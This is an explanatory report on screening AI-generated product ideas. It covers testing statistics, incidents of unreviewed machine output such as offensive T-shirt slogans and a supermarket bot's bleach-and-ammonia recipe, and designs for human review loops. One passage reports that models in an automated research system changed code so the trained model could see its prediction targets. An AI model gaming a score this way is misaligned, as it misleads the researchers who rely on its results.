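The last column is hypothetical, but it matters for a company that tests AI ideas without screening them. If easy generation lowers the share of helpful ideas from 10% to 2%, most of the company's winning results will be false positives, even though its tests are as good as before. Testing therefore works better after a decent screen has removed many of the weak ideas.

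Repeating the winning tests filters out most false wins. In the original example, a second round would confirm 64 of the 80 true wins and fewer than one of the false ones, but the other 16 helpful changes would fail the second test. In a comment on their paper, Kohavi describes a version with fewer repeats at Airbnb, where the search team used a stricter 1% threshold and repeated only tests with p-values between 0.01 and 0.10.

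Repeated attempts at the same idea raise the chance of a false win if the company keeps whichever version wins. A useless idea has a 2.5% chance of a false win in one test, but about a 12% chance of at least one false win across five tests.

Small tests can also produce very large apparent gains. Kohavi and colleagues describe a published test of two web pages that reported a 337% increase, based on responses from 3 of 82 visitors to one page and 12 of 75 to the other. The test would have needed about 41,600 visitors per page to detect a 10% improvement with 80% power. With about 80 per page, its power was roughly 3%. Even at Microsoft's success rate of 33%, a win from such a weak test would be false 63% of the time.

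### Where a live test can replace an opinion

If a team wants to reword a button on a shopping site, a developer can make the change in an afternoon, show it to a small share of visitors and switch it off if sales fall. If the site has many visitors, the test may give a reliable answer within weeks, so reviewers don't need to agree beforehand on whether customers will like the new wording. When a test is this cheap, fast and easy to reverse, a long discussion can cost more in staff time than the mistake it would prevent.

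AI coding tools make features cheaper to build, but they don't bring in more customers to test those features on. Detecting that 10% improvement takes about 83,000 visitors across both versions, so a site with a million monthly visitors could run 12 such tests a month if each visitor took part in only one. Detecting a 5% improvement takes four times as many visitors, so the same site could run only three. Large companies avoid this limit by running many tests on the same visitors at once, but a small company still needs someone to choose which ideas to test.

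People also have to decide what counts as success, because any change that improves the chosen number will pass the test. While Si and colleagues were developing their automated system, models several times changed the code in a way that gave the language model being trained access to the words it was supposed to predict. The researchers had to block this because it would have improved the score without improving the model. Similarly, a pushy design on a shopping site could pass a two-week test by raising sales, then drive customers away over the next year.

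The shoe with the folding heel is harder to test live. The company would have to pay for moulds and a production run before it could sell a pair, and it can't undo the release once customers are wearing the shoes. Wear on the hinge might take months to show. The company could put a page for the shoe online and count how many people ask to be told when it goes on sale. This would test demand on real shoppers instead of simulated ones, but it wouldn't test whether the hinge holds.

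An engineer can bend the shoe's hinge thousands of times in a machine before anyone walks on it. If the hinge might fail on a staircase, someone has to decide from the laboratory results whether the shoe is safe enough to sell, because testing it on customers could injure someone.

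## Machine-made products and recipes published without review

Some sellers test whole products on the public by publishing everything a machine generates and making only what customers order. They never read most of what they publish. Journalists documented the problems that got through in three cases, from 2013, 2023 and 2024. News reports can't show how often unread output causes trouble, because journalists have little reason to cover harmless output.

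### T-shirt slogans from a list of 700 verbs

Solid Gold Bomb was a small T-shirt company with staff in Worcester, Massachusetts. In 2011 its owner, Michael Fowler, started generating slogans by computer, and the catalogue grew from 1,000 designs to more than 10 million, as CNNMoney (2013) reported. He used a simple script, not a language model, to put words from lists into a fixed phrase.

In early 2012 Fowler applied the method to "Keep Calm and Carry On", a British poster slogan from the Second World War. The script kept "Keep Calm and" and added a verb and a short ending such as "on" or "her". Fowler imagined slogans like "Keep Calm and Nurse On". The script also produced "Keep Calm and Hit Her", "Keep Calm and Knife Her" and several slogans that encouraged rape. These slogans were on Amazon for about a year before a public outcry in March 2013.

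In an apology quoted in Popular Science's *“Keep Calm And Rape,” Plus 5 More Awful/Offensive/Hilarious Algorithm-Created Shirts*, Fowler wrote that he had cut 202,000 words to about 1,100. He then used slightly more than 700 of those, chosen for their length and for how closely the result would resemble the original poster. He told CNNMoney that he hadn't gone over the list carefully. ChannelX (2013), a news site for online sellers, argued that someone should have looked through it, which would take about an hour at five seconds a word.

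A reviewer could probably have removed the verbs for rape and stabbing in that hour, but might have kept "hit", which is harmless in most slogans and becomes a threat only in front of "her". To catch it, the reviewer would have had to read the full slogans. If the script had ten endings, 700 verbs would make 7,000 slogans, or about ten hours of reading.

Amazon shut down the company's account and let Fowler back three weeks later, but without the sales history that had helped his shirts rank high in searches. Orders fell from 400 a day to 100, according to WTVR's *Controversial T-shirt destroys business* (2013). In June 2013 the company closed and laid off its last three employees, and Fowler expected to owe $125,000. He later went back to selling computer-generated T-shirts. According to The Hustle's *Who makes those insanely specific t-shirts on the internet?*, he now takes words only from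 lists of popular names and applies an "element of scrutiny".

### A recipe for bleach and ammonia

In June 2023 the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave launched the Savey Meal-bot, a web tool that used generative AI to turn leftovers into recipes. Customers entered at least three ingredients and saw a recipe immediately, so staff could not read it first.

The company had other checks. Customers had to confirm that they were over 18 and would use the tool only for recipes. A notice warned that no human reviewed the recipes and that they might not be suitable for consumption. The company also told Newshub (2023) that it had rules to keep out items that weren't ingredients.

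Despite those rules, Liam Hehir, a political commentator, was able to enter water, bleach and ammonia. The bot returned a recipe for "Aromatic Water Mix" and recommended serving it chilled. Bleach and ammonia produce toxic chloramine gases, though many reports said the mixture would give off chlorine gas, which is also toxic. Gizmodo's *Supermarket AI Offers Recipe for Mom’s Famous Mustard Gas* carries a correction on this point. Other users got recipes containing glue, methanol and ant poison. Neither Newshub nor Gizmodo reported that anyone had made one of these dishes.

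Pak'nSave's parent company told Gizmodo that some people had used the tool "inappropriately and not for its intended purpose". That was true of Hehir, who knew what he was typing, but his prank also tested the bot and showed that it would write a cheerful recipe around whatever someone entered. A customer who didn't know that an ingredient was dangerous would have got the same recipe.

The company then appears to have replaced the free-text box with a fixed list of supermarket items. Museum of Failure's *AI Meal Planner* describes this change, and a commenter on Boing Boing's *Supermarket chain's AI meal planner recommends recipes for “poison bread sandwiches” and chlorine gas* also found that they could only choose from a list. A list of foods keeps out bleach, but recipes made from ordinary supermarket foods can still be unsafe. In the same discussion, someone posted a recipe for a chilled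 dip containing beaten raw eggs, and a reply suggests that it also contained shellfish.

By August 2023 the bot had produced about 35,000 recipes. The total was about 88,300 when Pak'nSave retired it in March 2025, according to PAK'nSAVE's *Savey Meal-bot* (2023), or roughly 630 recipes a week after the August reports. At a minute each, one person could have read them all in about ten hours a week, but only after customers had seen them.

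### Product titles that were chatbot refusals

In January 2024 shoppers found a dresser on Amazon whose name began "I'm sorry but I cannot fulfill this request it goes against OpenAI use policy". Nexa's *Amazon products called “I cannot fulfill that request”*, a mailing-list copy of a press report, mentions similar names on lawn chairs, office furniture and Chinese religious tracts. PYMNTS's *Scammers’ AI Mistakes on Display in Amazon Product Descriptions* reported dozens of such products.

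The details suggest that software copied a chatbot's replies straight into the listings. The dresser's name, quoted in Business Insider's *Amazon has been listing products with the title, 'I'm sorry, I cannot fulfil this request'* (2024), ended with "-Brown", so a program had probably added the colour to whatever text the chatbot returned. Another title, which the AI Incident Database records from a Washington Post article, was a chatbot's message that it had received no input. Tangermann's *Amazon Is Selling Products With AI-Generated Names* quotes a product description that still contained the placeholders "[task 1], [task 2], and [task 3]".

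Amazon removed product titles containing AI refusal messages and said it was strengthening its reviews to block similar spam, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Refusal Messages Flood Amazon with Bizarre Product Listings* (2024). Amazon therefore already had some kind of review system, but it missed titles that a search for the word "OpenAI" would have found.

A chatbot's refusal in a product title harms nobody, but it is good evidence that the seller didn't read the listing, and it suggests that many more listings went unread. Suppose a chatbot refuses 1% of requests for product titles. Sellers who read their titles will fix the refusals, so the ones on sale come from sellers who don't. Fifty visible refusals would then imply about 5,000 unread titles, of which 4,950 look normal. Some of those could describe a dresser that doesn't match the one in the box. If Amazon blocks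 the refusal phrases, titles containing them will disappear, but sellers will have no additional reason to read the others.

### The economic case for not reading everything

Boing Boing's *How an algorithm came up with Amazon's KEEP CALM AND RAPE A LOT t-shirt* (2013) quotes the blogger Pete Ashton explaining the reasoning behind such catalogues. Solid Gold Bomb paid nothing to create a design, submit it to Amazon or keep it there, so it lost effectively nothing if nobody bought the shirt and made money if the slogan turned out to be funny. Ashton counted 529,493 Solid Gold Bomb clothing items on Amazon.

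Reading each design would have added to its cost. At 400 orders a day, a catalogue of 10 million designs sells each one about once every 68 years on average. Reading them all at five seconds each would take about 13,900 hours, or seven years of full-time work, and the company had five workers in Worcester. At $20 an hour, that would cost about $278,000, more than twice the debt Fowler expected to end up with. That debt doesn't include the lost jobs or the loss of a business he had spent 20 years building, but a small company could reasonably decide that it couldn't read everything.

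Reading each slogan only when someone ordered the shirt would have been too late to save the company, which lost its business over pictures of shirts that, by Fowler's account, never existed. Those checks would have prevented the company from printing an offensive shirt by accident, and would have taken about half an hour a day for 400 orders.

Ashton's calculation is flawed because a bad idea costs a company little to drop while it is still private, but once published, it can cost far more than a good one earns. It can also harm people outside the company. A commenter under the Boing Boing article complained that half a million near-random shirts make it harder for shoppers to find one they want, which hurts other sellers.

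### Five harmful listings in half a million

A small random spot check is unlikely to find harmful listings when they are rare. Suppose a seller has 500,000 listings, five of them seriously harmful, and an employee checks 1,000 at random. Each harmful listing has a 99.8% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that the check includes at least one is 1 − 0.998⁵, or about 1%.

| Listings checked at random | Reading time at 5 seconds each | Chance of finding at least one | Chance of finding all five |
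|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 hours | 1% | almost 0 |
| 10,000 | 14 hours | 10% | almost 0 |
| 100,000 | 139 hours | 67% | 0.03% |
| 225,000 | 313 hours | 95% | 2% |
| 495,000 | 688 hours | about 100% | 95% |

These figures assume that the employee recognises every harmful listing on sight. That is optimistic, because the employee would read for an average of about 139 hours between harmful listings.

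Finding no harmful listings in a random sample of 1,000 also gives little reassurance. It shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.3% of all the listings are harmful, which could still be nearly 1,500 listings. Random checks are much better at finding common faults. If 5% of the listings have a garbled title, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 50 of them.

Solid Gold Bomb's problem was easier to find than the one in this example, because each harmful verb appeared in many slogans with different endings. Press reports quoted slogans with at least four such verbs (rape, hit, knife and grope). If the script used all 700 verbs equally often, about one "Keep Calm" slogan in 175 contained one of those four. At that rate, a reviewer who checked 500 random slogans from that series would have had about a 94% chance of finding at least one of them, in roughly 40 minutes.

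The same check across the whole catalogue would probably have missed them among millions of harmless shirts. Spot checks are therefore much more useful when a seller samples the output of each new script or word list separately before putting it on sale.

### Filters aimed at the harm

When harms are rare even within a batch, reviewers have to look where they are likely to be. In the example with 500,000 listings, a filter that flags 80% of the harmful listings and 1% of the harmless ones would flag about 5,000, including four of the five harmful ones on average. An employee could read those in seven hours. A random sample of the same size would contain 0.05 harmful listings on average.

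The 80% and 1% figures are invented, and a real filter could do much worse on harms its designer didn't anticipate. A list of banned words would catch "rape", but it would miss "hit" unless it also flagged baseball shirts that use the word. A word filter can also catch an unsuitable picture only if the picture has an accurate caption. The Hustle describes an Amazon seller called my-handy-design that generated more than 31,000 products, including phone cases, from a library of stock images. Some of the cases showed toenail fungus or heroin spoons.

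Restricting the inputs avoids part of this problem, because the seller no longer has to predict everything that could go wrong. Fowler's lists of names and Pak'nSave's list of foods both work this way. The restriction also reduces variety. A script that uses only names will never produce an offensive verb, but it won't produce "Keep Calm and Nurse On" either. Permitted items can still combine in harmful ways, as the raw eggs did, so a recipe tool also needs to check the finished recipe, including whether the chicken gets cooked.

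### Taking harmful items down

Even the 80% filter has only a one in three chance of flagging all five harmful listings, assuming it catches or misses each one independently. The seller therefore needs to be able to withdraw any that get through as soon as someone reports them.

Solid Gold Bomb was slow to remove offensive shirts. On Friday, 1 March 2013, the company apologised and said it had deleted the shirt that had drawn complaints. At noon on Saturday it still had 8,425 T-shirts on sale on Amazon, including "Keep Calm and Knife Her", according to the BBC's *Amazon row over 'rape' T-shirt*. The company said that any offensive items were "certainly in the deletion queue". By 14:00 shoppers could no longer buy any of its products.

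Amazon's British spokesman said the shirts were no longer available, but "Keep Calm and Hit Her" was still on sale on the British and German sites that Saturday, according to UPI (2013).

Deleting items one by one is slow because someone first has to find them all. A seller can act faster by recording which script and word list produced each listing. After the first complaint, one authorized person can hide everything from that script on every national site, then sort the good designs from the bad while the listings are offline. The seller loses some sales on harmless shirts, but Solid Gold Bomb lost sales on its whole catalogue for three weeks.

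Quickly withdrawing a T-shirt works because most of the damage comes from people continuing to see it. Withdrawing a recipe helps much less because a customer may be mixing the ingredients a minute after reading it, so recipes have to be checked before publication.

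## Designing a review loop people can keep up with

A company that wants people to check its ideas before customers see them has to fit the checking into the reviewers' available hours. Suppose the footwear company has 40 hours of reviewers' time and 2,000 AI-generated product ideas left after removing duplicates. Two people read each idea separately, and each reading takes two and a half minutes, the limit at MIT Solve. The 40 hours cover 960 readings, enough for 480 ideas, so a model has to choose which ideas people read.

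The figures in this design are illustrative, and no study has tested all its parts together.

### Dividing 40 hours among 2,000 ideas

The model ranks all 2,000 ideas, and the top 420 go to the main review. The other 60 places go to a random sample of the 1,580 ideas the model rejected.

| | Ideas | Readings | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main review | 420 | 840 | 35 |
| Random sample of rejected ideas | 60 | 120 | 5 |
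| Rejected and never read | 1,520 | 0 | 0 |

The team learns about false rejections from the sample. If the reviewers find no good ideas in it, they can use a common shortcut, the rule of three, which divides 3 by the sample size to get an upper limit, with 95% confidence, on the share of rejected ideas that are good. Here that limit is 3/60, or 5%, so up to 79 of the 1,580 rejected ideas could still be good.

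| Rejected ideas people read | Reviewer hours | Good ideas that could remain if they find none |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.7 | up to 237 |
| 60 | 5 | up to 79 |
| 200 | 16.7 | up to 24 |

These limits assume that reviewers recognise every good idea. If they pass only 70% of them, the limit for a sample of 60 rises to about 113. The team can lower this limit by combining samples from several rounds, as long as the model and the brief stay the same.

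The sample also shows whether the ranking is useful. If reviewers approve 10% of the ideas in the main review and 9% of those in the sample, the team could pick ideas for review at random and do nearly as well.

Bell and colleagues advise managers to decide how many good ideas they are willing to lose before choosing a cutoff, and to record that decision so they can compare it with the results. The cutoff in this design is severe. The model rejects 79% of the ideas, while Hyve's clients would accept losing 30% of the good ideas to remove half of all ideas. On the advertising platform, triage reduced the experts' work by only 28.4%. If the footwear company wants its model to reject no more than half, it can generate only 840 ideas for the same 40 hours of review.

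Reading 480 ideas twice works better than reading 960 once in the best-of-n calculation. If one reader's scores correlate with quality at 0.3 and readers' errors are independent, the average of two readings correlates at about 0.41. For ideas drawn at random, the top-scored of 480 would then be about 1.23 standard deviations above the mean in quality, compared with 0.97 for the top-scored of 960 read once. Reading 160 ideas six times would raise this to 1.63, but the model would then reject 92% of the pool, and the company would depend even more on the model's ranking.

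Two readers will also disagree on about 154 of the 480 ideas if each passes 20% and they decide independently. Reading those ideas a third time takes another 6.4 hours. If the team has only 40 hours in total, it can review about 414 ideas instead of 480.

### What the reviewer sees

De Freitas and colleagues propose several changes to how reviewers see ideas, and researchers in other fields have tried others. No one seems to have tested any of them on professional screeners of consumer product ideas.

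| Measure | Where the closest evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| Common format | Consumers rating product ideas |
| Hidden authorship | Experts guessing who wrote research ideas |
| Order of feasibility and novelty | Evaluators selecting innovations |
| Strongest case before scoring | No direct test |
| No rationales | Screeners of health ventures |
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Choices about meals and psychiatric risk |
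| Planted test items | Visual searches like those at airports |
| Monitoring overrides | Loan decisions and medical diagnoses |

**A common format.** De Freitas and colleagues suggest having a model rewrite every idea in one style, so that reviewers don't favor fluent writing. The benefit may be small, because rewriting students' ideas raised purchase intent by only 0.9 points in the Wharton experiment. It should be even smaller when one model wrote all the ideas, and larger when the pool includes employees' ideas. Reviewers can also read faster if every entry gives the customer, the need and the mechanism in the same order.

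The main objection to rewriting is that it can remove the detail that makes an idea good. For example, "a heel that folds into the sole" could become "a convertible shoe". The team can check for this by comparing 30 rewrites with their originals, which takes about half an hour. They can also let reviewers open the original when an entry seems vague.

**Hidden authorship.** The team would hide which model wrote each idea and which colleague wrote the prompt. This takes almost no effort, and it can work. In the research-idea study, experts could not tell AI ideas from human ones after a model had restyled them. The study doesn't show that hiding the author leads to better choices, and names can be useful. The consultancy engineer relied on them when judging proposals outside the engineer's own field. Similarly, if a foot surgeon wrote the prompt, a reviewer has some reason to take the resulting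 shoe idea more seriously. The team can reveal the name after the reviewer has entered a score.

In work by Grumbach and others, judging novelty before feasibility lowered the average but widened the spread. Innovation Growth Lab's *Zooming In or Panning Out* describes a related pilot experiment by Grumbach and Lane. It compares AI recommendations that cover both criteria at once with recommendations that arrive in stages, because people may not manage to combine everything in one judgment.

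Whether the extra spread is worth the lower average depends on how many finalists the company tests and how accurate the tests are. Suppose judging novelty first lowers the finalists' average quality by 0.1 standard deviations and widens their spread by 10%. If later tests identify the best finalist perfectly, the company gains with four or more finalists. If the test results correlate with quality at only 0.6, it needs about 13. This company plans to test several dozen concepts, so its reviewers score novelty first. Giving two separate scores takes a little longer than giving one, and there is still little evidence for scoring novelty first.

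De Freitas and colleagues also suggest having a model write the best possible argument for an idea before anyone scores it. Reviewers tend to weigh what could go wrong more heavily than what could go right, and the argument might balance that. For the folding heel, the argument could include the fact that many commuters already carry a second pair of shoes.

The advice to show reviewers the strongest case for each idea is hard to reconcile with their advice to withhold rationales, since a model writes both and both are persuasive. Unlike a rationale, a case written for every idea doesn't reveal the model's verdict, but it would probably raise the scores of weak ideas too, because a model can argue fluently for them. Reading a 100-word case also takes about 25 seconds, a sixth of the time for each idea. The team could test this only on ideas that the first two readers disagree about, showing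 the third reader the case for a random half of them. Concept tests would then show whether the extra ideas that passed were any good.

This design hides both the model's rationales and its recommendations from reviewers. De Freitas and colleagues call withholding rationales the cleanest design choice because of the MIT Solve results. But Lane and colleagues found that recommendations without rationales did help, so hiding those too needs a separate reason. The reason here is that the model's opinion has already determined which ideas reach the main review, and printing "pass" next to 420 of them would count that opinion twice.

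Without the rationale, reviewers can miss a useful fact, such as that a competitor already sells the same shoe. The team can keep such facts if each comes with a link that takes seconds to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task alone. Following a link to a competitor's shoe takes less effort than judging the idea unaided, but checking an argument about whether the market is ready for folding heels does not.

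### Judging before seeing the model's answer

A reviewer who scores an idea before seeing the AI's answer has their own opinion to compare with it. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think. Checklists and pauses before a diagnosis are earlier examples from aviation and medicine.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing designs with 199 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Participants saw pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. One design made people answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, then let them change their answer. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button. The comparison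 groups saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, and one of these versions also warned them when the AI was uncertain.

| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Got the whole task right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing helped people resist the AI's mistakes, but they still caught far fewer than people who had no AI. It did not improve results across all questions, most of which the AI got right. Results did not differ significantly among the three forcing designs, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than a 30-second wait.

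Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off between how well a design worked and how much people liked it. The trade-off looks manageable, since participants rated the forcing designs 2.95 for complexity on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64 for the others, and the differences in trust and preference were not significant. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from the forcing designs, so a manager who assigns the same screen to everyone may help some reviewers more than others.

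Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* reports that three forcing interventions failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people's judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. Showing them part of the AI's explanation and leaving them to work out the rest reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but showing the full explanation worked better. Those answers are easy to check once they are explained, unlike a prediction that commuters will buy folding heels. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns more generally that too much disruption can overload people and make their work worse.

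Evidence from online shopping also supports delaying the AI's opinion. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews influenced shoppers most when they came first and were negative. Once shoppers had read other customers' reviews, the summaries had much less effect.

Having the footwear company's reviewers judge each idea before seeing the model's answer adds almost no time if most of them never see that answer. Showing it after each of the 960 readings, with 20 seconds to reconsider, would add 5.3 hours.

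Hiding the model's recommendation doesn't help if reviewers can guess it, and they can if they know that the main review consists of the model's favourites. The team therefore mixes the 60 rejected ideas with the other 420 in random order, without labels. Reviewers know only that one idea in eight was rejected. This also makes the sample fairer, because reviewers who knew they were reading rejects would probably expect little from them.

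### Separate votes and a human tie-breaker

People who judge first may also ignore good advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on topics including skin cancer diagnoses, fake videos and hotel reviews. When people's first judgment was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time.

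The researchers propose keeping the two judgments separate. A person and the AI each decide without seeing the other's answer, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. If people are right with probability p and the AI with probability q, and their errors are independent, the final decision is right with probability

pq + p²(1 − q) + (1 − p)qp

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, only the person is right, or only the AI is right. With p at 0.65 and q at 0.70, the result is 74%. If the AI instead advises the person, and people accept right and wrong advice at the rates seen in these datasets, the result is about 69%.

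Across the ten datasets, separate judgments beat AI advice by 4.45 percentage points. They did 10.4 points better when the AI was right, which was 77% of cases, and 11.9 points worse when it was wrong. If those two effects stayed the same, separate judgments would lose their advantage once the AI's accuracy fell to about 53%.

That is a serious concern for unusual ideas. When the AI was wrong, the tie-breaker sided with it more than half the time, which suggests that the cases that were hard for the AI were often hard for people too. If a reviewer and a model both reject the folding heel because hinges sound fragile, nobody else reads it. Berger and colleagues also combined decisions that people had already made, so their results don't show how reviewers would behave if they knew about the tie-breaker.

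In this design, the method would save little reading. In the datasets, 22% to 49% of cases needed a tie-breaker. But here the model has already recommended every idea in the main pile, so each idea the reviewer rejects would trigger a tie-break. If the reviewer rejects 80% of them, the 840 readings would cover about 467 ideas instead of 420. Using the method on all 2,000 ideas would take about 111 hours if a third of them needed a tie-breaker.

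The footwear company can still use the advice on who should break ties. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, the least accurate people gained 17 points over AI advice when the tie-breaker was one of the most accurate people, but lost about one point when the tie-breaker was one of the least accurate. Junior staff can therefore do many of the first readings, while the most experienced reviewer spends 6.4 hours on the 154 ideas on which they disagree.

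### Planted test items

A reviewer who looks at hundreds of poor ideas can't easily tell whether they are still paying attention. Airport X-ray screeners have the same problem, because almost no bag contains a weapon. Many airports use software called threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag and then tells the screener whether they caught it.

Laboratory evidence suggests why this could help. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and others later found that short bursts of searching in which targets were common, with feedback, helped people keep finding rare ones.

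Ideas are harder to plant than weapons because nobody can be certain that an untested product would fail. The team can plant ideas with a definite flaw, such as a children's shoe with a magnet small enough to swallow, or a $40 boot with $200 of electronics in it. It could also plant past products that sold well, provided reviewers don't recognise them.

Planting only bad ideas could lead reviewers to reject more of everything, including the strange ideas they already undervalue. Later experiments by Wolfe's group suggest that frequent targets mainly make people more willing to say they have found one, and do less to improve their ability to spot them. Planting a mix of good and bad ideas reduces the risk of over-rejection.

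Having reviewers rate the same idea more than once can show whether their standards have changed. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) found that scientists' ratings of the same research idea rose by 0.61 points on a 0–10 scale between two waves of the study. The researchers had also tuned a model to the first set of ratings, and its apparent improvement disappeared once they allowed for the change in the scientists' standards. A company that trains its triage model on last spring's scores could have the same problem. It can check by having its reviewers rate the folding heel at the start and end of each round.

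Reading planted items leaves less time for real ones. If six reviewers read ten each, the 60 readings take two and a half hours, and the main review shrinks from 420 ideas to 390. Ten items are also too few to rank individual reviewers, because someone who catches 80% of flaws on average will catch six or fewer out of ten about 12% of the time by chance. The results are more useful for assessing the whole panel, especially for comparing the first and last hours of a session. Reviewers should know in advance that the pile contains planted items, or they may feel tricked when they find one.

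### Reading the override log

Many companies track how often people override the AI because their software already records it. But a low override rate alone doesn't show that reviewers are rubber-stamping.

A high rate isn't necessarily good either. *Overcoming Aversion to AI Based Recommendation Systems in Innovation* warns that innovation managers may ignore useful AI tools because they prefer their own judgment. Chan's loan experiment suggests that what people are paid for can matter too.

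The ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed show that a high override rate can look like healthy independence even when many of the overrides are wrong. In about 34 of every 100 cases, the person's first judgment differed from the AI's. Based on the averages they report, people kept their own answer in about 24 of those 34 cases, an override rate of 71%. The AI had been right in about 14 of those 24. Rewarding overrides would have made these people's decisions worse.

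The footwear company needs a log that helps it tell good overrides from bad ones. For each idea, the log records the readers' first scores, the model's score and the final decision. Planted items show whether reviewers were right to disagree with the model, and concept tests show this for the ideas that pass. The company should also send a few rejected ideas to a concept test, because the log alone can't show whether reviewers were right to reject them.

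The team can measure the model's influence directly by showing its score to the third reader for a random half of the 154 split ideas. If third readers pass 60% of the ideas when they see a high score and 40% when they don't, the score changes the pass rate by about 20 points. With 77 ideas in each half, one round could detect a 20-point effect but would probably miss a 10-point one. The team should run this test in a different round from the one on the strongest case, or it will be hard to tell the two effects apart.

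### An owner who can stop intake

All these measures depend on the 40 hours staying available. If a colleague generates another 2,000 ideas on Thursday, reviewers will have to halve the time they spend reading each idea or let the model reject nearly 90% of the pool. Someone therefore needs the authority to refuse the new batch.

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, studied people who supervise AI agents, including in a computational biology laboratory. They argue that a person can intervene usefully only if they know what the system can do, can see what it is doing and can control it. Otherwise, the supervisor becomes a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for failures that others caused. They recommend that organisations assign oversight only to people who have the time, training, authority and expertise to do it.

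Their evidence is about software that acts on files and data, but the same risk applies to idea screening. A product manager who signs off a list of 60 concepts may look responsible for the 1,520 ideas nobody read. At the footwear company, a named owner instead signs off the cutoff, the reviewers' hours and the sample size, because a person made those decisions.

The owner sets the number of reviewer hours before anyone generates ideas. If each idea gets two readings of two and a half minutes, one reviewer hour covers 12 ideas, so a department that wants people to read 600 has to provide 50 hours. This rule may annoy teams that can generate ideas much faster than people can review them. It also delays work when a competitor launches something unexpected, so the owner needs to be able to borrow reviewers quickly.

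Recording reviewers' reasons helps the company learn from its mistakes. If a rival succeeds with a folding heel in two years, the team can look up whether its reviewers doubted the hinge or the demand. Writing a sentence after every reading takes about 20 seconds, or 5.3 hours for the round. Choosing a reason from a short list takes perhaps three seconds, or 48 minutes for the round, and the owner can ask for full sentences only on the split ideas. The form should be the same length whether or not the reviewer agrees with the model, since extra paperwork would discourage overrides.

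De Freitas and colleagues describe a longer-term problem with letting AI do most early screening. Junior employees lose the work that would have taught them to judge ideas, and nobody may notice until the company meets a problem the tools can't handle. Giving juniors the first readings helps with this. De Freitas and colleagues also warn that a company can drift away from its customers if models write, screen and test the ideas. Only contact with real customers helps prevent that drift.

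### Limiting submissions at the US National Institutes of Health

A large research funder has already limited how many applications researchers can submit because of AI. In July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced a limit of six applications per principal investigator per calendar year, effective 25 September 2025. The limit covers new applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions, with exceptions for training and conference grants.

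The NIH gave its reasons in a notice titled *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications*. AI tools let researchers produce applications quickly, and some had submitted more than 40 in a single round. The agency feared that such numbers would strain its peer review system. Under the same notice, the NIH will not treat applications substantially developed by AI as the applicants' original ideas.

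Critics object that the NIH's cap of six applications a year also restricts people who write every word themselves. A scientist who leads several collaborations can reach six without any AI, and one whose salary depends on grants may need many attempts when success rates are low. The cap may also do little to limit total volume, because the NIH acknowledged that relatively few investigators submit more than six a year. If thousands of researchers go from two applications to four, they double the work for reviewers while staying under the cap.

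A simple cap on applications is easier to enforce than a rule against AI text, because the funder can count applications more reliably than it can tell who wrote them. It also makes applicants choose their best proposals before submitting, which saves reviewers' time.

For a company, that last benefit depends on how well people choose. At Procter and Gamble, participants who used AI picked the best of their five ideas only 37% of the time. If reviewers can read 480 ideas, a company with 40 employees could cap each person at 12, but this would leave much of the screening to people who may be poor at judging their own ideas. When one team generates the entire pool, a cap per person doesn't help, and the owner has to limit the number of ideas per brief instead.

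### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They should also be able to remain aware of automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

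Ordinary product ideation is generally not a high-risk use. The Act's list covers areas such as employment, education, credit, policing and migration, which don't include ranking ideas for shoes. Using the same model to evaluate employees could fall into the employment category, for example if a company based promotions on how the AI scores each employee's ideas.

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them, The National Law Review reported that month. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the list, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

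Article 14 is still a useful checklist for a company that doesn't have to follow it. However, the awareness of automation bias it calls for is a weak safeguard, because a reviewer can know about the bias and still follow a convincing recommendation. The planted items and the random test of the model's influence would give the company evidence about what its reviewers do.

### Who invented the folding heel?

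If the company wants a US patent on the shoe, it has to name a human inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court held that an AI system can't be one. Under the US Patent and Trademark Office's current guidance, issued in November 2025, AI is a tool, like laboratory equipment or software. An AI-assisted invention must meet the same test as any other: a person must have conceived it, meaning they formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention in their mind.

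The 2025 guidance replaced and fully withdrew a version from February 2024, so applicants can no longer rely on the older document. The 2024 version used a test for joint inventors to decide whether a person had contributed enough alongside an AI. It also stated that someone who merely recognises an AI's output as an invention is not necessarily its inventor. Examiners follow the new guidance, but courts have the final say, and they have not yet settled how conception applies when a model supplies most of the details.

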